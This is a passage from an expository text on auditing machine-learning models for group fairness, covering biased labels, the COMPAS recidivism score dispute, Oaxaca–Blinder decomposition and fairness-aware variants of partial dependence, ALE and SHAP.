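This mechanism can produce a group-specific effect when groups receive unequal care. Suppose the risk of death is 0.10 without asthma, 0.20 with asthma and ordinary care, and 0.06 with asthma and intensive care. In group A, 90% of asthma patients get intensive care, and in group B only 20% do. The average risk for asthma patients is therefore 0.074 in group A and 0.172 in group B. Asthma appears to lower the risk by 0.026 in group A and raise it by 0.072 in group B, although the disease is equally dangerous in both. An auditor who saw only these curves might suspect that the model is unfair to group B, when the hospital had undertreated that group's asthma patients.

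Selection can distort a slope in a similar way, because a lender learns whether people repay only if it has lent them money. Suppose the true risk of default is 0.10 without late payments. With one late payment, it is still 0.10 for people with savings but 0.30 for people without. Half of the applicants have savings, but the files do not record this. If loan officers approved everybody in group A, a late payment adds 0.10 to the recorded risk there. If in group B they asked applicants with a late payment whether they had savings, and approved only those who did, a late payment adds nothing to the recorded risk. A model trained on these files would predict no added risk from a late payment for any future applicant in group B, including those without savings.

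Courts have the same difficulty. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that a judge wants to know what a defendant would do if released, while the records show only what people did after the judge's actual decision. A model may also be built on data from a different population than the one it is used on. The developers of the Ohio Risk Assessment System based it on 452 defendants in Ohio, and courts elsewhere in the country then adopted it.

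### Real differences, and why the records cannot identify them

A feature may also predict differently between groups when every record is correct, as late payments would if group B's contracts carried heavier penalty fees. A real difference between groups need not be innate. Zink and colleagues, for example, attribute the higher cancer rate among Black participants to several factors, including access to care, screening and environment.

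Recorded data alone rarely show which of these causes is at work. Let $\beta_g$ be the slope of the outcome on the true feature in group $g$, after any treatment. Let $\lambda_g$ be the reliability of the recorded feature and $d_g$ the share of outcomes that reach the files. If the errors are random, the recorded slope is

$$b_g = d_g \,\lambda_g\, \beta_g$$

Each group has one recorded slope and three unknown quantities. The table gives four explanations for recorded slopes of 0.03 in group A and 0.06 in group B.

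| Explanation | Group A: $d \times \lambda \times \beta$ | Group B: $d \times \lambda \times \beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| The feature is less reliable in group A | 1 × 0.4 × 0.075 | 1 × 0.8 × 0.075 |
| Fewer outcomes reach the files in group A | 0.3 × 1 × 0.10 | 0.6 × 1 × 0.10 |
| Past help halved the effect in group A | 1 × 1 × 0.03 | 1 × 1 × 0.06 |
| The groups really differ | 1 × 1 × 0.03 | 1 × 1 × 0.06 |

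A model that fits the records perfectly will have the same two slopes in all four cases, so its predictions can't show which case applies. Other patterns in the data offer hints, since random error spreads out the recorded feature and a low detection rate lowers the whole curve. But true differences between the groups in the feature's spread or in starting risk could produce the same patterns. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus explained in a 2020 essay, which Stoyanovich and Wood reprint for their students in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, that many causal models can produce the same data, so a researcher also needs experiments, expert knowledge and explicit assumptions.

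### What outside data can add

The most direct check for an unreliable feature is to measure it twice. If two reports of the same fact have independent errors of the same size, the correlation between them equals $\lambda$. In the employer's example, a second test would correlate with the first at 0.8 in group A and 0.5 in group B. Dividing the recorded slopes by these correlations gives 1 in both groups, so unreliable scores explain the whole difference. The check fails if the two sources share errors, as two credit agencies might if they receive the same faulty report from a bank.

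Measuring unrecorded outcomes requires a source that does not depend on the same officials. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues describe two examples. Researchers in Seattle used surveys and direct observation to estimate who was delivering drugs, and found that the concentration of police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for white people who did. Another team used mobile phone movements to measure speeding, and found that the number of speeding tickets varied between neighbourhoods even after they accounted for actual speeding. Such data also have errors, since people may conceal offences in a survey. Where the true outcome is expensive to collect, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting it for a small part of the population, which may be enough to compare models even if it is too little to train one.

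An investigator can separate past treatment from the underlying risk by finding cases in which similar people were treated differently for reasons unrelated to their risk. A lender could approve a small random sample of applicants it would normally refuse and observe how many repay. Hospitals usually cannot withhold care at random, as Caruana and colleagues note, so doctors have to recognise patterns such as the one for asthma. Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest using the considerable randomness in human decisions. If some judges release defendants whom others would detain, researchers can use the difference to estimate what detained people would have done if released.

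If no such data exist, an auditor can still ask how large a fault would have to be to explain the result. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, developed this kind of sensitivity analysis for risk scores that use arrests in place of offences. On two criminal justice data sets, they found that even small biases in the labels could cast doubt on the conclusions of a fairness analysis. In the example above, where the slope is 0.03 in group A and 0.06 in group B, unequal detection would fully explain the difference only if police detected offences in group B at twice the rate in group A. If surveys suggested that the rate was at most 1.3 times as high, correcting for it would lower group B's slope to about 0.046 on group A's scale. That is still about 50% larger than group A's slope, so the auditor would have to look for another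 cause.

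## Recidivism risk scores: a worked example

Much of the research on unfair models uses data from Broward County, Florida. Officials there used a risk score called COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), mainly to decide whether to release defendants before trial. The company Northpointe, now called equivant, computes the score from a questionnaire and the defendant's criminal record. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), published by the news organisation ProPublica, reported that the score was biased against Black people. The dispute that followed involves nearly every difficulty described so far.

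### ProPublica's data and the first dispute

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the data. The journalists obtained the scores of 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 assessed before trial, and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, they found errors in 3.75%. They counted a defendant as a recidivist if a new arrest followed within two years. Scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica treated 5 or more as "higher risk". For defendants with two years of records, the results were:

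| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk score, among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Low score, among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among those with a higher-risk score | 63% | 59% |
| New arrest, among those with a low score | 35% | 29% |

ProPublica based its accusation on the first two rows. Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the conclusion, and the company's defence relied on comparisons like those in the last two rows, where the groups look more alike. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* replied that these were different quantities from the ones it had reported. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, also argued that the journalists had not shown racial bias. About 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants were arrested again, and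 Corbett-Davies and Goel would expect any accurate score to have unequal error rates when rearrest rates differ like this.

ProPublica also fitted a logistic regression to 6,172 defendants and reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher-risk score than comparable white defendants. The model adds a constant 0.477 to the log-odds for Black defendants, so the percentage increase in probability depends on the defendant's other characteristics. For a man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge, no prior offences and no later arrest, the probability rises from 18% to 26%, which is the reported 45% relative increase. With five prior offences, it rises from 45% to 57%, a relative increase of about a quarter. The model has no interaction terms, so it cannot show whether a prior offence counts for more in one group.

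A separate analysis tested whether the score's effect on later arrests differs by group. Compared with a low score, a high score multiplied the rate of new arrests by 3.61 for white defendants and 2.99 for Black defendants. ProPublica concluded that the score performs differently across racial groups, although the difference narrowly missed the usual significance level (p = 0.057). The size of the difference also depends on whether effects are measured as ratios or in percentage points. In the table above, going from a low to a higher-risk score adds 30 percentage points to the arrest rate of white defendants and 28 to that of Black defendants. The ratios differ mostly because Black defendants with low scores had a higher arrest rate than white defendants with low scores.

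### Subgroups in a model of the score

Herbinger and colleagues used ProPublica's file on violent recidivism to demonstrate GADGET, their algorithm for finding subgroups with different feature effects. They applied ProPublica's cleaning rules and kept only Black and white defendants, which reduced the file from 4,743 people to 3,373. They then trained a support vector machine, a model that can draw a curved boundary between two classes, to predict whether a defendant's risk score was high or low. The model used five features: age, number of prior crimes, whether the charge was a felony, ethnicity and gender. The researchers called ethnicity and gender "inadmissible".

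On average, predicted risk fell with age. It rose steeply with the number of prior crimes up to about ten, then declined slightly. It was only slightly higher for Black defendants than for white defendants, and for women than for men. But the ICE curves differed widely, and PINT, the shuffling procedure, flagged all five features as interacting.

GADGET split the defendants first by age, at about 32, and then by number of prior crimes, at about four. Splitting them into these four subgroups removed 86% of the variation in the feature effects. Among defendants with few prior crimes, predicted risk was high at age 20 but dropped quickly and stayed low after 32. Among those with more than four, it fell only slowly with age. The differences by ethnicity and gender were larger for older defendants with many prior crimes and younger ones with few, and remained slight in the other two subgroups.

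Herbinger and colleagues write that these differences "might be due to a potentially learned bias". The caution is justified, because the pattern could also come from the probability scale. The two subgroups with larger differences combine one trait that raises the score with one that lowers it, so their predicted risks are likely to lie away from 0 and 1, where the same change in log-odds moves a probability furthest. ProPublica's regression for the violent score illustrates this. It adds 0.659 to the log-odds of every Black defendant and has no interactions. For men with a felony charge and no later violent arrest, its coefficients give these probabilities of a higher-risk score:

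| Age and prior offences | White | Black | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25, one prior | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| Under 25, ten priors | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| 25 to 45, one prior | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| 25 to 45, ten priors | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

The largest gaps appear in the same two kinds of subgroup that GADGET picked out. An auditor would have to repeat the search on the log-odds scale before claiming that the score treats ethnicity differently in those subgroups. The constant 0.659 would still need an explanation.

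The result for gender is less secure. In ProPublica's regression for the violent score, women were less likely than comparable men to get a higher-risk score, the opposite of what the support vector machine learned. The two models adjust for different variables, and Herbinger and colleagues warn that GADGET may give different results for a different fitted model. They also note that their model only imitates the scores, so it does not support conclusions about what the commercial software learned.

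### Comparing the score with later arrests

A model of the score cannot show whether a difference between groups is justified, because it contains no information about what defendants later did. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, add that information by fitting two models to the same people and the same features. The "mimic model" predicts the risk score. The "outcome model" predicts the event that the score is supposed to forecast. Both are additive models with pairwise interactions, the readable type from the pneumonia study. An auditor can therefore subtract one model's curve for a feature, $h_j$, from the other's:

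$$\Delta_j(x_j) = h_j^{\text{score}}(x_j) - h_j^{\text{outcome}}(x_j)$$

Where $\Delta_j$ is positive, the score assigns more risk to that value of the feature than the outcomes support. To separate real differences from noise, Tan and colleagues train both models on many overlapping subsets of the data and compute a confidence interval for $\Delta_j$. They first check that the score rises in a straight line with the log-odds of the outcome, and stretch or compress its scale if it doesn't. Otherwise, the two curves could differ merely because the score's scale was uneven.

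They tried the method on two scores whose construction was at least partly public. One assigns points for three circumstances of a police stop in New York, with weights of 3, 1 and 1. Using 126,457 stops and 40 features, the mimic model recovered these weights and gave all other features zero weight. The other was a Chicago police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting. The police said it used eight of the 16 features in the published data, and the mimic model gave almost no weight to the other eight, which included race and sex. Those eight features were useful to the outcome model, however.

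In a third data set, from the online lender Lending Club, having a mortgage raised the risk of default more for loans issued in 2007 and 2008, around the American housing crisis, than for later loans. This interaction was much weaker in the lender's risk score, perhaps because the company updated its model slowly.

For COMPAS, Tan and colleagues used the general score, which covers any new offence, and found:

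- The effect of prior offences was about the same in both models.
- The age curves agreed between 20 and 70. At 18 and 19 the score was low, while the arrest records put risk at its highest.
- The score rated Black defendants as riskier, and white defendants as less risky, than the arrest records supported.
- It overstated the risk of women and understated that of men.

Some of these differences concern few people, since only 3% of the defendants were between 18 and 20, and 19% were women. The youngest defendants' low scores may also be due to the simplicity of the scoring formula. In the outcome model, very young age interacted strongly with gender, the severity of the charge and the length of stay. A formula that handles such interactions poorly might have to lower the score for all young people.

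An earlier draft, *Detecting Bias in Black-Box Models Using Transparent Model Distillation*, states more bluntly that COMPAS "is biased" for some age and race groups. It also reports a group-specific effect that was similar in the score and outcome models. For women, predicted risk rose sharply with more than 10 to 20 prior offences and was lower with few, while for men the interaction between sex and prior offences was nearly flat. The score was therefore at least following the arrest data, though someone who looked only at the score might have suspected unfair treatment of women with long records.

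The mimic model, however, was a poor copy of COMPAS. Its typical error was 2.0 points on the ten-point scale, and the scores have a standard deviation of 2.8, so it reproduced only about half of their variance. A random forest did no better. Adding 3,000 defendants reduced the error only to 1.98, which suggests the problem was missing features rather than too little data.

Tan and colleagues also devised a test for missing features. If COMPAS uses information that predicts arrests but is absent from ProPublica's data, both models should make larger errors for the same people. The correlation between the two sets of errors was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three scores. The test cannot detect the kind of missing feature that would trouble an auditor more, one that influences the score but is unrelated to later arrests.

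### How the shape of the age effect changes the role of race

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, challenged both ProPublica and Tan and colleagues. Their argument starts with COMPAS's heavy dependence on age. In Northpointe's guide for practitioners, the violent score is a weighted sum of the defendant's age, the age at first arrest and several subscales, such as history of violence. Only the two ages can lower the score. At any given age, the lowest score should therefore belong to people who were first arrested at that age and have no points on any subscale.

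Rudin and colleagues plotted the raw scores, before conversion to the ten-point scale, against age and examined the lower edge of the cloud of points. If the guide's formula were exact, the edge would be a straight line, but it bends. For the general score, it falls by 0.056 per year up to about age 33, by 0.033 up to about 50 and by 0.021 after that. For the violent score, it falls by 0.205 per year until about age 22 and much more slowly after that. The method assumes that the data contain such lowest-risk people at most ages and that each input adds to the score separately, and nobody outside the company can fully verify either assumption.

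ProPublica's regression used three age bands: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. It treated a 26-year-old the same as a 44-year-old, although the reconstructed curve puts their general scores about 0.8 points apart. Black defendants in Broward County were also younger than white defendants, with median ages of 27 and 33 according to an earlier version of the paper, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018). Both medians fall in the middle band, but the curve puts them 0.34 points apart, and in ProPublica's regression this effect of age may appear as an effect of race. The groups' average ages probably differ by less than six years within a single band, so the medians alone are not enough to estimate how much of ProPublica's race effect would disappear with a finer control for age. The 2018 version wrongly described ProPublica's regression as assuming a straight-line effect of age, and the final version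 corrected this.

To check for an effect of race, Rudin and colleagues subtracted the age curve from each score and predicted the remainder from criminal history and the two ages, with and without race. For the general score, adding race lowered the typical error of a linear model from 0.573 to 0.562 and that of boosted trees from 0.521 to 0.506. The models without race were almost as accurate, so the researchers concluded that COMPAS has "at most weak dependence on race" once age and criminal history are taken into account.

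A small gain in accuracy can conceal a sizeable group gap, though. If about 60% of the defendants are Black and race is unrelated to the other features, a constant gap of $d$ between the groups reduces the mean squared error by $0.6 \times 0.4 \times d^2$. For the linear model,

$$0.573^2 - 0.562^2 = 0.0125 = 0.24\,d^2, \qquad d \approx 0.23$$

This is as large as the difference that four years of age makes for a defendant under 33. If race is related to the other features, the same gain in accuracy corresponds to a larger gap. COMPAS does not take race as an input, so any such gap must come from other information. Rudin and colleagues had no data on the 12 questionnaire items about work and education or the 10 about substance abuse, and they expected both subscales to correlate strongly with race.

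They also showed how much age alone can contribute to the differences in error rates that ProPublica reported. A rule that predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or younger has a false positive rate about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants and a false negative rate about 10 points higher for white defendants. The gaps for COMPAS are roughly twice as large. Age could account for a good part of the disparity, although the age rule and the COMPAS cutoff label different numbers of people as risky. It is a separate question whether giving young people higher scores is fair when one group is younger.

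Northpointe replied in the same journal. According to the rejoinder by Rudin, Wang and Coker, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), the company called the formula in its guide an informal description and said that transformations of variables were beyond the guide's scope. Rudin, Wang and Coker take this as a sign that COMPAS transforms age. Northpointe also objected that they had counted past charges, while COMPAS counts arrests. When they repeated the analysis with arrests, they found a somewhat clearer relation between the score and criminal history, which weakens their earlier impression that criminal history hardly mattered.

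### Arrest as a record of offending

Everyone in this dispute measured recidivism by arrests or charges, but some people who reoffend are never caught. If police catch a larger share of reoffenders in one group, counting actual reoffending would change both ProPublica's figures and Northpointe's defence.

Suppose, for illustration, that police caught 90% of Black reoffenders and 75% of white reoffenders, and that within each group the chance of being caught did not depend on the score. ProPublica's counts would then give:

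| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest, among those with a higher-risk score | 63% | 59% |
| New offence, among those with a higher-risk score | 70% | 79% |
| Higher-risk score, among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Higher-risk score, among those with no new offence | 41% | 15% |

In the arrest records, a higher-risk score means about the same for both groups. Under the assumption that police catch a larger share of Black reoffenders, it would mean less actual offending for Black defendants than for white defendants, and the gap in false positives would grow from 21 to 26 percentage points. If police caught a larger share of white reoffenders, the correction would go the other way. The court records do not contain detection rates, so they cannot show which case applies.

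The same problem affects the comparison of the mimic and outcome models. Tan and colleagues warn that past discrimination may have biased the arrest records. If police detect offences by Black defendants more often, the outcome model already overstates their risk, and the score overstates it further. The two models' agreement on prior offences also does not prove that the score weighs them fairly, since heavier policing inflates both past and new arrests.

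Violent offences offer a partial check, since evidence cited by Corbett-Davies and Goel suggests that arrests for violent crime match victims' reports reasonably well. ProPublica found that Black defendants were also about twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly rated as a higher risk for violence. The disparity is therefore unlikely to come only from the policing of minor crime. This evidence is limited, however, because only 652 of the 4,020 people in the data on violent crime were recidivists. In their rejoinder, Rudin and colleagues agree that counts of past convictions would be a better basis for risk scores than arrests or charges, but they did not have complete conviction data. Using convictions would exclude some unfounded arrests but would still miss offences that police never detected.

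### What outsiders can establish about COMPAS

Rudin and colleagues object that Tan and colleagues' curves may not describe COMPAS at all, because a curve for age or race can absorb the influence of missing questionnaire answers. This is a strong objection to reading the curves as parts of the company's formula. The comparison with outcomes can survive it. Write $x$ for the features in ProPublica's data, $z$ for the missing ones and $Y$ for a new arrest. Suppose the score, expressed as a probability $S$, is correct given everything in $x$ and $z$. Averaging over the missing features then gives

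$$S = P(Y=1 \mid x, z) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad E[S \mid x] = P(Y=1 \mid x)$$

Perfectly fitted mimic and outcome models would therefore agree, whichever features were missing. A reliable difference between them means the score is too high or too low for some people, judged by arrests. Tan and colleagues compare the models on the log-odds scale, where averaging over missing features is not exact, so small differences deserve little weight.

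Independent evidence supports the result for women. Among people whom COMPAS rated high risk, 47.5% of women and 61.2% of men were arrested again within two years. Northpointe offers a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

The result for race is harder to interpret. Tan and colleagues found that the score overstates the risk of Black defendants relative to white defendants with the same age, record and other measured features. Yet Black defendants were arrested more often in every risk category. Both can be true because, when a score is noisy, people from the group with more arrests overall will tend to have more arrests than others with the same score. In the employment example, members of the less skilled group likewise performed worse than others with the same test score. This effect can outweigh a moderate overstatement of Black defendants' risk.

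These analyses can't show which questionnaire answers cause the remaining gap, or whether Northpointe had good reason to include them. The *Official Response to Science Advances* from equivant says that most of the 137 items are not inputs to the risk score. Someone with the formula could change a defendant's answers about work one at a time and record how the score changes. Northpointe says every agency using COMPAS already has full access to its variables and scoring rules, so a county could run that test itself.

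## How much a feature contributes to the gap between groups

A feature can have very different effects in two groups and still contribute little to the gap between them. If borrowers in both groups averaged only 0.1 late payments, the lender's slopes of 0.05 and 0.15 would make the average predicted risk 0.01 higher in group B. The same slopes matter far more when late payments are common, especially if one group has more of them.

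Suppose the lender's borrowers have these histories:

| Late payments | Share of group A | Share of group B | Risk, group A | Risk, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 30% | 20% | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 20% | 30% | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Group A averages one late payment and group B averages two. The average predicted risk is therefore 0.15 in group A and 0.40 in group B, a gap of 0.25. Part of this gap comes from group B having more late payments and part from its steeper slope.

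### The Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition

Labour economists face the same problem when they study wage gaps. Women may earn less than men because they have fewer years of experience, or because employers pay them less for each year. In 1973 Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published a way to separate these two causes. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar et al., 2026) describes their method, the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, as a standard tool that researchers still use for gaps in wages, education and health.

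The analyst fits a straight line in each group, with starting point $\alpha$ and slope $\beta$. If $\mu$ is the group's mean for the feature and $\bar y$ its mean outcome, then

$$\bar y_B - \bar y_A = \underbrace{(\mu_B-\mu_A)\,\beta_A}_{\text{explained}} + \underbrace{\mu_B(\beta_B-\beta_A) + (\alpha_B-\alpha_A)}_{\text{unexplained}}$$

The explained part comes from differences in the feature, here the borrowers' histories, and the unexplained part comes from differences in the lines. For the lender, the explained part is 1 × 0.05 = 0.05. The lines have equal starting points, so the unexplained part comes only from their different slopes and is 2 × 0.10 = 0.20.

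This version takes group A's slope as the reference. An analyst can equally well take group B's slope, which gives 1 × 0.15 = 0.15 for histories and 1 × 0.10 = 0.10 for slopes. Splitting the gap into three parts shows where the two versions differ:

$$0.25 = \underbrace{1 \times 0.05}_{\text{longer histories}} + \underbrace{1 \times 0.10}_{\text{steeper slope}} + \underbrace{1 \times 0.10}_{\text{both together}}$$

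The last 0.10 exists only because group B has both more late payments and a steeper slope. The first version counts it under slopes and the second under histories.

Analysts have tried to avoid choosing one group as the reference. Averaging the two versions gives 0.10 for histories and 0.15 for slopes. Fitting one line to all borrowers and using its slope as the reference gives 0.13 and 0.12 if the groups are the same size. Quintero and colleagues object that these compromises are just as arbitrary as choosing one group.

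The choice of reference group can reverse a conclusion. Quintero and colleagues compared the death rates of men and women in the records of 3,429 intensive-care patients. Among 816 patients with a moderately raised heart rate, the death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher for men. With women as the reference, differences in age, blood pressure and other measurements at admission added 2.1 points to this gap. With men as the reference, the same differences reduced it by 0.7 points, although this reduction was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

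Quintero and colleagues repeated the comparison in 139 overlapping subsets of the patients. With linear regression, at least one of the two parts changed sign in 27 subsets. With TabPFN, a neural network pretrained to make predictions from tables, this happened in 76. Most of these reversals could be noise, since only 2 of the 27 and 19 of the 76 were significant at the 5% level. The test was also lenient, because it required only one of the two conflicting estimates to differ reliably from zero. They recommend that analysts always report both versions.

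With a single feature, the explained part changes sign between the two versions only if the two slopes have opposite signs, and the unexplained part changes sign only if the lines cross between the two group means. Neither is true of the lender's model, so histories and slopes each widen the gap in both versions.

Dividing the unexplained part between slopes and starting points is less reliable, because the contribution of a feature's slope depends on where the feature's scale begins. Suppose the lender recorded the number of on-time payments out of 12 instead of the number of late ones. The predictions would stay the same, and with group A's slope as the reference, the unexplained part would still be 0.20. But it would consist of −1.00 for the slopes and +1.20 for the starting points, because a count of zero would mean that all 12 payments were late. *Generative AI and the Reorganization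 of Labor Demand* (2026), which uses the decomposition to compare jobs before and after the arrival of GPT models, interprets the unexplained part only as a total.

### Why the unexplained part is not proof of discrimination

When analysts apply the decomposition to recorded outcomes, such as wages or actual defaults, the unexplained part also includes the effects of anything missing from the records. Suppose a late payment adds 0.0375 to the risk of default for people with savings and 0.1625 for people without, in both groups. If 90% of group A but only 10% of group B have savings, the average slopes are 0.05 for group A and 0.15 for group B. An analyst without data on savings would report an unexplained part of 0.20 or 0.10, depending on the reference. With savings in the data, it would be zero under either reference. Faulty records, such as an unreliable count of late payments in one group,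 can also produce an unexplained part.

Discrimination can also be hidden in the explained part. If the lender steered group B towards contracts with higher penalty fees, and the fees caused further missed payments, the longer histories would result from unequal treatment. The two averages and slopes alone don't show what would happen if someone changed the groups' characteristics. *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* (2017) discusses the additional conditions needed for the decomposition to show this.

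The unexplained part is zero if an analyst decomposes the predictions of a model that does not use group membership. Such a model applies one formula to everyone, so differences in its inputs account for the whole gap. If the lender replaced group with district, the decomposition would attribute the gap to late payments and district, even if district were only a stand-in for group.

### Fairness partial dependence

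Quintero and colleagues point out that PD, ALE and SHAP were designed to describe how one model behaves in one population, not to split a gap between groups into each feature's contribution. Several newer methods adapt them to compare groups.

Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2024), in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, modified partial dependence. Their method needs the model, the applicants' features and their group membership, as well as the actual outcomes if the auditor wants to compare error rates. As in ordinary PD, the auditor gives every applicant the same value $v$ for one feature. Instead of averaging the predictions, the auditor then recalculates a statistical test of fairness:

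$$F_j(v) = h\big(f(v, x_{-j}^{(1)}), \dots, f(v, x_{-j}^{(n)})\big)$$

Here $f$ is the lender's decision and $h$ is the test statistic. For demographic parity, $h$ is the usual chi-squared statistic,

$$h = \frac{n\, w_A w_B\, (r_B - r_A)^2}{r(1-r)}$$

where $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the groups' shares of the applicants, $r_A$ and $r_B$ are their refusal rates, and $r$ is the overall refusal rate. A value above 3.84 indicates unequal refusal rates at the 5% level. The output is a curve of this statistic across the feature's values. Hurlin and colleagues call a feature a "candidate variable" if the curve falls below the critical value anywhere.

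The researchers tried the method on 1,000 German consumer loans, 310 to women and 690 to men. One decision tree failed the test of demographic parity (p = 0.0216) although it did not use gender. The six candidate features included the loan's duration, the credit history and whether the applicant had a telephone. When the researchers treated every applicant as having no telephone, the p-value rose to 0.5195, while the AUC fell only from 0.8393 to 0.8325. Retraining the tree without a candidate feature worked less well. For example, the tree still failed the test when retrained without credit history, and its AUC dropped to 0.6727 when retrained without account status.

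The telephone feature was only weakly related to gender and to default. Hurlin and colleagues explain that features can reveal gender in combination, so fixing one of them may be enough to break the link. But the method tests many features and values on the same data and keeps those that pass, so some are likely to pass by chance. The German dataset was too small for a separate test set. The researchers replicated the analysis on 8,575 Taiwanese credit-card clients who were not in the training data. Giving everyone the same bill amount in a boosted-tree model raised the p-value from 0.0218 to 0.5786 and lowered the AUC from 0.7701 to 0.7608.

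Passing the test also does not mean the model has become useful and fair. Suppose the lender in the loan example has 1,000 borrowers, half in each group, and refuses anyone with a predicted risk of 0.30 or more. It refuses nobody in group A and 70% of group B, so the statistic is 538. If everyone had zero or one late payments, the lender would refuse nobody and the gap would vanish. If everyone had two or three, it would refuse all of group B and none of group A. Late payments count as a candidate variable only because the lender would approve everybody in the first case.

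### Fairness-aware ALE plots

Giannopoulos, Sacharidis and colleagues (2023), in *FALE*, made a similar change to accumulated local effects. The auditor chooses a measure of unfairness $u$, such as the absolute difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions, and divides the feature's range into intervals. The members of both groups in an interval first all receive its lower edge as their value, then its upper edge. The curve adds up the resulting changes in $u$:

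$$\mathrm{FALE}_j(v) = \sum_{k=1}^{k(v)} \big[\, u_k(z_k) - u_k(z_{k-1}) \,\big]$$

Here $u_k(z)$ is the unfairness among the people in interval $k$ when their feature value is $z$. The method requires the model, the features, the group labels and a choice of intervals. It requires outcomes only if $u$ uses them. The plot centres the curve at zero and shows how many members of each group lie in each interval.

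Giannopoulos and colleagues applied the method to a boosted-tree model that predicts which people in US census data earn more than $50,000 a year. The overall difference in favourable predictions was 0.177, to women's disadvantage. According to the plot, the difference was considerably larger among middle-aged people and slightly smaller among young people.

The curve adds up what happens when people move across each age interval, so it leaves out other differences between people in neighbouring age bands. It is therefore not quite the same as the gap measured separately at each age, and an auditor who sees a peak in middle age should also calculate the gap within that age band directly.

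If $u$ is the difference in average predicted risk, the lender's curve rises by 0.10 with each late payment, which is the difference between the two slopes. The curve would be the same if both groups had identical histories, because each step compares the groups at the same number of late payments. Adding 0.10 to group B's risk at every number of late payments would not change the curve either. Fairness-aware ALE therefore shows how the gap changes along a feature, but not how much of the overall gap the feature produces.

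### Telling groups apart by their SHAP values

SHAP values can also divide a gap among features. If an analyst averages each feature's SHAP values within each group and subtracts one group's averages from the other's, the differences add up to the gap in average predictions. When the SHAP calculation treats features as independent, late payments contribute 0.10 to the lender's gap and group membership contributes 0.15. These figures equal the averages of the two Oaxaca–Blinder versions.

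Averages can miss differences that cancel out. Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, therefore compare the whole distribution of SHAP values. They say that a model gives *equal treatment* if people's SHAP values contain no information about their group. To test this, an auditor needs the model, the features and the group labels, but no outcomes:

1. The auditor computes the SHAP values of people whom the model has not seen, leaving out the value for the protected attribute.
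2. The auditor trains a classifier to predict each person's group from these SHAP values.
3. The auditor measures the classifier's AUC on another set of people.

If $c(\phi)$ is the classifier's score for a person with SHAP values $\phi$, the AUC is

$$\mathrm{AUC} = P\big(c(\phi_B) > c(\phi_A)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\big(c(\phi_B) = c(\phi_A)\big)$$

for a random member of each group. A value reliably above 0.5 means that the classifier can tell the groups apart.

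Because a person's SHAP values determine the prediction, equal treatment in this sense guarantees demographic parity, but the reverse does not hold. Ferrara describes a model that favours a group through one feature and disadvantages it through another, so the acceptance rates are equal. In one test by Mougan and colleagues, a model used Californian census data to predict whether people commuted for more than 20 minutes. A classifier given only the predictions could not tell Asian from Black people (AUC 0.502), but one given the SHAP values could to some extent (AUC 0.677).

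The earlier version of the lender's model with different starting points also has equal refusal rates despite unequal slopes. Its SHAP values for late payments are −0.075 in group A and −0.125 in group B for borrowers with no late payments, and 0.075 in group A and 0.125 in group B for borrowers with two. A decision tree could use these values to separate the groups perfectly, but logistic regression, which Mougan and colleagues used in their main experiments, would have an AUC of 0.5 because group B has both the lowest and the highest values. In their comparison of classifiers on census income data, the AUC for one model ranged from 0.634 with a decision tree to 0.821 with logistic regression. A failure to separate the groups may therefore only mean that the auditor chose the wrong classifier.

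A better-than-chance result is also hard to interpret. The classifier can achieve one even when the lender treats two people with the same history identically, although Ferrara writes that such a result proves that the model treats the groups differently. Suppose the lender used one slope of 0.10 for everyone, with the histories in the table above. Group B would have higher SHAP values simply because it has more late payments, and the AUC would be 0.75.

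The AUC also doesn't measure the size of a difference. If the slopes were 0.100 and 0.101, each number of late payments would still produce a slightly different SHAP value in each group, and with enough data a flexible classifier could separate the groups perfectly. An auditor can use the test to decide which features to examine, but then has to compare the slopes and the histories separately.

### Bias probes

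A lender may withhold its individual predictions because a competitor could use them to copy the model. In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu propose an audit in which the lender reveals only comparisons. The auditor chooses one person from each group, and the lender returns the difference between their decisions. If 1 means refusal, the difference is −1, 0 or 1. The average over many random pairs equals the difference in refusal rates, however the auditor forms the pairs.

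To examine one feature, the auditor averages the differences for pairs with particular values of it:

$$e_j(v_A, v_B) = E\big[\,f(X_B) - f(X_A) \;\big|\; x_j^{A} = v_A,\; x_j^{B} = v_B\,\big]$$

This is the *bias probe* for feature $j$, where $X_A$ and $X_B$ are the two people. The auditor needs the lender's answers and a pool of people with known features and groups. The output is a surface showing where in the feature's range the decisions differ most.

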